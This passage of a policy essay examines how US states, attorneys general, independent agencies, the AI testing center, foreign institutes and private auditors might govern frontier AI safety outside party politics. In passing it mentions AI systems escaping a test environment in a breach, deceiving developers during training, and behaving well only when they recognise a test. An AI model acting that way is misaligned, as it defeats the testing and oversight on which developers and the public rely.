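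A statewide initiative is still possible. About half the states let citizens put a proposed law on the ballot if they collect enough signatures. One of them is California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 voters wanted mandatory tests but neither party offered them. A ballot measure on testing alone would pass 70 to 30. Besley and Coate's theory of initiatives fits this case well.

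A ballot measure requiring tests of AI models would be harder to pass than polls suggest. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent more than $200 million on a California initiative that let them keep treating drivers as contractors, and it passed with about 59% of the vote. AI companies could afford to spend as much against mandatory tests, and voters who support tests in a poll may hesitate after months of advertising about lost jobs and China. California's legislature also generally can't amend a law that voters have passed without their approval. If the measure defined a frontier model by a fixed amount of computing power, a training method that needed less of it could make the definition useless within a year. The drafters could let an agency update the threshold, but the measure's effect would then depend on who ran the agency.

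### Attorneys general and sector regulators

In 43 states, voters elect the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, separately from the governor. This is a small version of the divided executive that Berry and Gersen proposed. It has produced more cooperation between the parties on AI than Congress has. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about chatbots that harm children. In December, 42 wrote about chatbots that flatter users or encourage delusions, and asked for independent audits and incident-reporting procedures. Forty had also written to Congress to oppose the moratorium on state AI laws.

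State attorneys general have a long history of joint action on consumer protection, including the tobacco settlement of 1998. They cooperate less when the opponent is the federal government. The political scientist Paul Nolette has found that states' lawsuits against federal policy increasingly come from attorneys general of one party, usually the one that doesn't hold the presidency. Protecting children from chatbots resembles the tobacco case, but a fight over federal preemption could easily divide them by party.

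The clearest action on frontier safety came through charity law. OpenAI began as a non-profit, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say when it restructured its business in October 2025. Both Democrats, they allowed the change on conditions, including that a safety committee controlled by the non-profit could still stop the release of a model. The conditions gave a safety rule legal force without a vote in any legislature, but this method works only for a company with a charity in its structure.

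California's attorney general also enforces SB 53, and HB 286 would have given Utah's attorney general the same role. Even in a state without a frontier law, an attorney general could argue that a company deceives its customers if it publishes a safety plan and then ignores it. That argument would hold companies to the plans they publish but would not require them to publish any.

Sector regulators oversee AI in the industries they already regulate. The Food and Drug Administration has authorized more than a thousand medical devices that use AI. In December 2023 the national association of state insurance commissioners adopted guidance on insurers' use of AI, and about half the states, under governors of both parties, have since taken it up. Eleven states elect their insurance commissioner, so voters there can also influence AI policy through a separate election.

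This approach works poorly for frontier models because a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any one sector. The Food and Drug Administration can reject a diagnostic tool built on a model, but it has no authority over how the model is trained. Sector regulators can do more about catastrophic misuse by protecting the likely targets. Federal energy regulators, for example, already impose cybersecurity standards on the companies that run the power grid, and stronger standards would help against attackers who use AI. No sector regulator covers loss of control inside a laboratory, such as the July breach that began in one of OpenAI's tests.

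A specialized agency may also follow the president's position instead of offering an alternative. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Federal Trade Commission voted unanimously on July 1, 2026, to invite public comment on a draft policy statement. Under the draft, federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to displace state law.

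### One rulebook or fifty

The industry argues that separate state rules conflict and are costly to follow. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, whose trade group represents technology companies, gave an example from online safety at a panel on December 1. Some laws require companies to verify users' ages while also restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do it. States may also define an AI product differently, so a company has to work out whether each state's law covers it. Schruers thinks small businesses suffer most and that some services will leave the strictest states.

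Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that his group counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law, and that its chief economist estimated preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would come from higher tax revenue if companies adopted AI faster, a forecast that uses the group's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. Only about $39 billion, or 6% of the total, doesn't depend on that forecast.

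Cato makes a more serious argument about democracy. A company can't easily build one model for California and another for Utah, so a California or New York law can become national policy in practice, even though people in Utah can't vote in either state's elections. A single federal law would at least come from a legislature that everyone helps to elect.

States reply that Congress has not passed one. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze on state AI laws in the Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. They warned that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize" the freeze in court against other state measures. The signers were less than 3% of the country's state legislators, so the letter is better evidence that the objection had spread across many states than that many legislators held it. Fiefia,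 who signed it, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

At the same panel, Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, suggested as a compromise that Congress match the strongest state protections in federal law. Courts would continue to set aside a state rule only when it directly conflicted with a federal one.

The industry's argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general. Two laws conflict if obeying one means breaking the other, as in Schruers's age-verification example, but most differences between the frontier laws don't create such conflicts. New York requires companies to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days, as Utah's bill would have. A company that reports to every state within 72 hours meets all three deadlines, though emergencies have shorter ones. The main duties in HB 286 also wouldn't affect small businesses,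 since they apply only to companies with $500 million in revenue.

Duplication is a more realistic problem. If all fifty states copied Utah's requirement for quarterly reports on internal models, a large developer would file 200 reports a year. It could send every state the same document, but each state would need someone able to understand it. The contest between state lawmakers and lobbyists can also be uneven. According to AP, Monique Priestley, a Democratic representative in Vermont who has another full-time job, said that 166 of the state's 482 registered lobbyists weighed in on her data privacy bill, which the governor then vetoed. A single federal agency could employ more experts, but companies would then need to win over only one agency.

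Frontier laws could still conflict if, for example, one state required a company to keep a copy of a dangerous model as evidence and another required the company to delete it. HB 286 addressed part of this problem by letting Utah's AI office accept alternative procedures if federal reporting rules were at least as strict. States could do the same for each other's rules without waiting for Congress.

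### Whether the states add a dimension

Whether state frontier AI bills pass mostly depends on which party controls the state. California and New York, which have the strongest laws, are Democratic states, while Utah's Republican leaders let a similar bill expire. If the states were deciding separately, at least a few Republican states would probably have passed frontier laws, given how many Republican voters want more regulation.

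The legislators' own opinions don't explain that result well. Utah's committee supported HB 286 with no votes against it, and all ten Republicans in California's Senate backed the mild version of SB 53. The resistance in Utah, Florida, Louisiana and Missouri came largely from Washington. The political scientist Daniel Hopkins argued in *The Increasingly United States* (2018) that Americans now choose state officials largely according to their views of the national parties. A Republican state leader who fights the White House over AI therefore risks angering primary voters who like the president, and can expect little credit from Democrats. Fiefia's win suggests this risk may be smaller than legislative leaders think.

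Separate elections have worked better for data centers and electricity prices, which people notice where they live, than for frontier safety. Attorneys general have worked together across party lines mainly to protect children and consumers. Voters in these places have not had a separate say on whether a company should test its models for catastrophic risks.

State laws can still matter a lot without adding a dimension to party politics. A federal safety law has to get past the filibuster and the president, while a state law needs one sympathetic legislature and a governor. Laws in California and New York reach all the main developers because they all do business there. Safety advocates could lose in most of the country and still have rules that cover the most advanced models, unless Congress or the courts override those rules.

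Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in the coming session, this time from the Senate. He told the December panel that Utah lawmakers are considering whether to make audits mandatory. Cox has now asked for some of what the bill contains. Another 8–0 committee vote would prove little, since the House debated the last bill but never held a final vote on it. A recorded floor vote after another White House memo would show how many Utah Republicans are willing to treat frontier safety as a state matter.

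## Whether non-partisan bodies stay outside the party contest

State legislators who want frontier safety rules run for office under a party label, so a president from their own party can pressure them, as the White House did in Utah. Governments sometimes avoid this problem by giving a decision to unelected officials. Most rich countries set interest rates this way. An equivalent body for AI could test frontier models whichever party was in power, provided the parties left it alone. The United States has had a small testing body since 2023, and its history gives some idea of how likely the parties are to do that.

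### What delegation is for

Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), asked which tasks suit appointed officials better than politicians. In their model, a policy's result depends on the policymaker's effort, ability and luck, and the public sees only the result. Politicians want to win reelection, so they gain nothing from doing better than they need to win. Top officials want to look talented because a good reputation leads to better jobs, so every improvement in the result helps them.

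Both work until the cost of a little more effort equals the reward for it. If reelection and a reputation for talent are each worth one unit, the rewards for extra effort are

official: s² / (s² + n²)

politician: 1 / √(2π(s² + n²))

where s measures how much ability varies from one policymaker to another and n measures how much luck varies. The table sets n at 1.

| How much ability varies (s) | Official's reward for extra effort | Politician's reward for extra effort |
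|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

When policymakers are about equally able, a future employer learns little about an official from a good result, so the official has almost no reason to try. When ability varies widely, a good result is strong evidence of talent, so the official works hard. The politician tries less in that case, because reelection depends mostly on how able he or she turns out to be. A politician who badly wanted to stay in office would try harder at every level of variation, but would still try less as ability varied more.

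Testing a frontier model probably belongs in the bottom row. Few people can design a test that catches a model behaving well only because it recognizes the test, and a minister can't easily tell in advance who they are. Alesina and Tabellini (2004) gave further criteria in a working paper with the same title. Officials do better where a small, powerful group has a lot at stake, or where a government will later be tempted to break a promise. Politicians do better where the public may change its mind, where one policy affects many others, and where the losers need compensation.

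The case for leaving decisions to officials applies well to frontier testing. A government can promise to hold back any model that fails a safety test, then find just before an election that the failing model belongs to one of the country's most valuable companies, which gives it a reason to break the promise. The case for leaving decisions to politicians applies to job losses from AI, because someone has to decide who pays to help the people who lose work.

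An appointed body can also carry out a policy that neither party campaigns on. Between 1979 and 1981 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, pushed interest rates to nearly 20% to stop inflation. No candidate would have wanted to run on that, and the Fed did it under both Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan. In the example of the hundred voters, neither party offers "fast but tested". If Party A won and a testing agency kept its legal powers, the country would get that combination anyway.

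Politicians have to create the agency, though, and they may not want to. Alesina and Tabellini expect them to keep any task that involves distributing benefits, because they use such tasks to build winning coalitions. AI testing may therefore be easiest to delegate while few people vote on it. If advocates make it matter to more voters, politicians will have more reason to keep control.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

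The main objection to delegation is that it can hide a choice about values inside a technical decision. Suppose testers estimate that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone kill a million people, and that it would save 5,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research. On average the model would cause 100 deaths a year and save fifty times as many people. Someone who considers a million deaths at once far worse than the same number spread over centuries could still want to prohibit it. Testers can improve the estimates, but they can't use their expertise to determine whether that view is right. If they set a pass mark, voters may never learn that it depends on a choice about values.

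Voters also can't easily replace the officials. Alesina and Tabellini cite the economist Christian Schultz, who found that appointed officials are less polarized than partisan politicians but slower to adjust when public preferences change. Chief Justice John Roberts made a constitutional version of this argument in the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), quoting Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Roberts also doubted that independence from the president produces neutral experts, since agencies that escape the president's control often end up more obedient to Congress.

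Defenders of delegation can answer that legislators should make the choices about values and leave the measuring to experts. The FRONTIER Act does part of this by defining a catastrophe, but it leaves outside assessors to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, which is also a choice about values. A law could instead set the highest acceptable probability of such a catastrophe, but legislators would have to defend that number to voters and may prefer the vaguer wording for that reason.

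The objection also matters less if, without a testing body, company executives would decide how much risk everyone else should bear, since voters can't remove them either. But an official body improves on this only if outsiders can check its reasoning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting the outputs of AI systems on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. The same warning applies to an agency that declares a model safe but keeps the test results secret.

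### Four protections

Legislators usually try to protect an independent body by giving its members fixed terms, limiting how many can come from one party, providing money that doesn't depend on a yearly vote, and requiring it to publish its work. The table compares six bodies by what the law gives them.

| Body | Fixed terms | Limit on one party | Own funding | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
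| Federal Reserve Board | 14 years, removal only for cause | None | Yes, from its own earnings | Reports to Congress twice a year |
| Federal Trade Commission | 7 years, but removal at will since June 2026 | Three of five members | No | Rules and orders |
| National Transportation Safety Board | 5 years, with protection now in doubt | Three of five members | No | Accident reports |
| US AI testing center | None | None | No | None |
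| UK AI Security Institute | None | None | No | None |
| EU AI Office | None | None | No | A list of the most powerful models |

None of the six bodies has all four protections, and the three AI bodies have almost none. The Federal Reserve is probably the most independent of the six, even though the law doesn't limit how many governors can come from one party. This suggests that secure jobs and funding matter more than party balance.

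A non-partisan body can be vulnerable through its budget even when nobody fires a board member. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, spent several years countering false claims about elections, and Republicans complained that this work singled out conservatives. During Trump's second term the agency lost billions of dollars from its budget and more than 1,000 people, a third of its staff, according to *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain* (Matishak and Smalley, 2026). It has had no Senate-confirmed head since January 2025. Its cyberdefense work was never very partisan, but it shared a budget with the election work, which had become partisan.

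### The Federal Trade Commission and the removal ruling

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used to have three of the four protections. Congress created it in 1914, and it enforces about 80 laws against unfair competition and consumer deception. This makes it one of the few regulators with authority over almost any AI company. It has up to five commissioners. A president could fire one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

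In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. Trump chose a new chair, and the former chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as is customary, leaving two members from each party. In March he fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and lower courts sided with her.

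On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her by 6 votes to 3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president, and that this is possible only if the president can fire them. The majority classed the FTC's work as executive when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that the Constitution doesn't mention the removal of officials and that Congress had created independent agencies since 1887.

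On the same day, the justices voted 5–4 to let Lisa Cook remain a Federal Reserve governor while she fights her removal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, treats this as upholding the Fed's protections. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrower decision based on the government's failure to let Cook answer the accusations against her. Either way, the majority exempted the Fed because of a long American tradition of independent central banking, and a new AI agency would have no such tradition.

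The limit on how many commissioners can come from one party still exists, but a president can satisfy it by leaving seats empty. According to Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Allows President To Remove FTC Commissioners*, the commission had two members after the ruling, both Republicans. Its unanimous vote on July 1 to seek comment on a draft AI policy therefore showed only that two Republicans agreed. Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, finds that the draft closely follows the administration's AI agenda, including Trump's order against "woke AI". Law360's *A Single-Party FTC May Make Complaint OKs Easier, At A Cost* observes that fewer dissents may make it easier for the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, to pursue his plans. But reporters, courts and voters can also learn from written dissents what a decision left out, and the commission no longer has a Democrat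 to write one.

The ruling may have changed less than this suggests. The law firm Weil points out that the White House was already steering the commission's priorities, and that the effect will depend on what future presidents do. A Democratic president could now fire both Republicans on the first day in office.

Congress still has some ways to limit a president's influence over an agency. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation of members, a minimum number present before the agency can act, and a supermajority for its decisions. All three make it harder for an agency to act, so who benefits depends on what happens when it does nothing. Suppose an AI commission has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes. If the law lets companies release a model unless the commission objects, the two minority members can stop it from blocking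 a dangerous model. If the law forbids release without approval, they can stop it from approving a harmless one. A minimum attendance rule also means that a president can leave an agency unable to act by firing members. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump had fired a member and left it with too few.

*Trump v. Slaughter* also forces a trade-off between a new agency's power and its independence. Roberts wrote that the old precedent might still cover an agency that exercises no executive power. A body that only tested models and published the results might therefore keep members whom a president couldn't fire. If it could also block a release or fine a company, the president could almost certainly remove them. The leading safety bills all give enforcement to an executive department, so how strictly they were enforced would depend on who was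 president.

### Three names in three years

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the institute's tasks were to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and bring together people working on responsible AI.

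In June 2025, Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that national security had been used as an excuse for "censorship and regulations" for too long. Yet FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that the center's main work was more or less the same. It still evaluated models, made voluntary agreements with companies and helped write voluntary standards, although with more attention to foreign systems. By 2026 its scientists were examining unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to the Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026).

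So the center's technical work survived a change of party fairly well. It came under more pressure in 2026, as the models became more dangerous and the White House paid more attention to them. In April the administration hired Collin Burns as director and forced him out within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realized Burns used to work for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs the parent agency, has since also been the center's acting director.

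A rule about party membership wouldn't have helped Burns, because the problem was a former employer. Most people who can evaluate frontier models have worked for one of the few companies that build them. Some of those companies now fund opposing sides in elections, so having worked for one can look like a political affiliation.

The center has also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. The same month, the administration said it had finished its framework for testing advanced models but disclosed neither the document nor the measures it would use, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. A company can therefore pass a federal test without the public knowing what the test measured.

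After Trump ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", the center got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan for three of the center's senior officials to answer to Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director. The following month, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cited two former officials who said the White House had asked the center's officials to report to it informally. Critics in the report fear that the administration could alter or soften findings to suit the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could be true, since a White House that takes the tests seriously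 has more reason to control the results.

Trump has also created a separate Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend a federal response to advanced AI, including how companies should report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Because the force belongs to the White House, it can't check the president's policy from outside, though it may produce good recommendations.

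### Putting the center into law

Congress has never passed a law establishing the center, so a president could close it. A bill by Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the FRONTIER Act, would make the center permanent. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee unanimously approved the bill in late June. The bill would provide $20 million a year, twice the center's budget.

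In FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Obernolte said CAISI needed closer to $100 million. He had withdrawn an amendment for that amount because nobody yet knew how much the center would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for it. Kratsios agreed in July that the center needed more money, partly because people who can test frontier models earn far more in private companies. OpenAI has also asked for more support for the center.

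Few other safety proposals have won this much agreement. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff would again suspect a pseudo-consensus, since a center that runs voluntary tests restricts nobody. But funding and a legal basis would help the center whether or not Congress later makes the tests compulsory.

A statute would make it harder to abolish the center, but it would do little to stop a president from choosing its head or ignoring its findings. The $20 million is only permission to spend, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Requiring the center to publish a summary of every evaluation within a set number of days would probably make it more independent than any rule about the director's term, because Congress and the courts could see at once if it failed to comply. The summaries could leave out anything that would help someone build a weapon.

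### Britain and the European Union

Britain's institute has had an easier time than the American one. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as its American counterpart. Labour won the election in July 2024, kept the institute and increased its funding. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech. A center-left government dropped the word "safety" four months before Trump's administration did the same, so a new name isn't good evidence of partisan interference.

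The institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of the American center. It has kept publishing research and gives away its testing software. But it has no more legal protection than its American counterpart. It is part of a government department, and Labour still hasn't introduced the frontier AI bill that was meant to make it more independent. Its stability probably comes from agreement between the two main parties, and could end if they started to disagree. A Reform UK government, for example, would have no obligation to keep a project that the Conservatives started and Labour continued. The institute also can't force a company to submit a model or delay a release, which gives the industry less reason to lobby against it.

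The EU's AI Office, which began work in 2024, has legal powers that the other two lack. It can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and, from August 2026, fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue under the AI Act. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a dangerous model.

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and follows the priorities of the Commission's leaders. They come from 27 countries and several party families, so no single election can hand the office to one party, but they can still agree to enforce the rules leniently. The Commission also wants Europe to catch up in AI, and the office must promote the technology as well as police it, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power in the 1950s. The office has had the power to fine companies for only four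 months, too short a time to judge how it will use it.

### An investigations board

Proposals for new American bodies often copy the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and recommends changes but can't impose them. The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, introduced it, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, cosponsored it. ExecutiveGov reports that the board would determine the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. It would have no power to regulate, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability because of its findings.

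That last provision should make engineers more willing to admit mistakes, because someone who knew why a test environment failed to contain an agent could tell the board without helping a prosecutor. Since the board wouldn't exercise executive power in the usual sense, Congress might be able to protect its members from removal even after *Trump v. Slaughter*. No court has settled that, and in 2025 Trump removed a Democratic member of the transportation board itself.

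A closer precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which Biden's administration created in 2022 with members from government and industry. In a 2024 report, the board blamed Microsoft's poor security for a Chinese intrusion into officials' email. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating another Chinese operation, against American telephone companies. The board rested on an executive order, so establishing a body by statute would be an improvement.

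The proposed board would open a case only after a majority vote, whereas the transportation board must investigate every civil aviation accident. If a president's allies held most of the seats, they could decline to investigate a company the president favored. The bill does require the board to publish its criteria for choosing cases, so outsiders could at least notice a refusal that didn't fit them. A stronger safeguard would be to require an investigation after certain incidents, such as any in which a model gains unauthorized access to another organization.

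The board would also start work only after a cyber incident. The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify, but a model that deceived its developers during training without breaking into anything probably would not. CISA, which has lost a third of its staff, is a poor place for a board that has to seem above politics.

### A select or joint committee

Congress could also create a committee for AI. A joint committee draws members from both chambers, while a select committee usually belongs to one and lasts a limited time. Either could consider the whole subject, but House committee chairs, who would lose influence, have lobbied against the idea.

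Resistance from existing committee chairs can limit what a new committee can do. In 2007, Nancy Pelosi created a House select committee on energy and global warming over the objections of John Dingell, who chaired the committee with authority over both. The select committee couldn't write legislation. It held hearings for four years, and Republicans abolished it when they took control of the House in 2011. An AI panel created in the same way could keep attention on frontier safety but would depend on other committees to move a bill.

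The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress set up in 1946, could write legislation, and no more than five of its nine members from each chamber could come from the same party. It was powerful, and the parties mostly cooperated. It was among the strongest supporters of nuclear power in Washington and part of the closed arrangement that Baumgartner and Jones described. Balance between the parties protected it from partisan conflict but did not make it careful, because members of both parties wanted to promote nuclear power.

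An AI committee could become captive in that way too. Its members would volunteer, and those from states with large AI companies would have the most reason to. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus already plans to do some of a committee's work. According to Lau and colleagues, its members will use contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to assess what happened when an AI system malfunctions. Because the caucus can't compel testimony, its members will learn mainly what those contacts choose to tell them.

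### Licensed private auditors

Another way to keep testing out of party politics is to take it out of government. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed with Trump in September, which Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) describes as "morally binding", relies partly on private auditors. The companies are supposed to hire their own auditors and set up independent board committees to receive the reports, but the administration hasn't said how it will check that they do. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring the largest developers to use a licensed organization. Trahan's revised version would add audits of work in which AI systems help build their successors.

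Private auditors can work under any president, and companies may be more willing to share secrets with them than with a government office. The usual danger is that the company pays the auditor. Esther Duflo and three other economists studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the firms that checked their pollution. In a two-year experiment, published in 2013, they randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

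AI audits could copy all three changes. A levy on developers could pay for them, and an official could assign the auditors and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Auditing AI would be harder than auditing pollution in Gujarat, because a pollution reading has a correct answer while experts still disagree about how to test a model for deception. Random assignment would also have few possible pairings to draw from, because there are only a few developers to audit and few organizations able to audit them.

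Someone still has to decide which auditors are good enough. American accountants largely policed themselves until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, and Congress then created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. In a 2010 case that Roberts relied on, the Supreme Court struck down some of the board members' protection from removal. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official in the Commerce Department would write the rules for assessors. A president who disliked strict audits could choose an official who would license lenient firms, or leave the job without a permanent holder, as the administration has done at the testing center since the summer.
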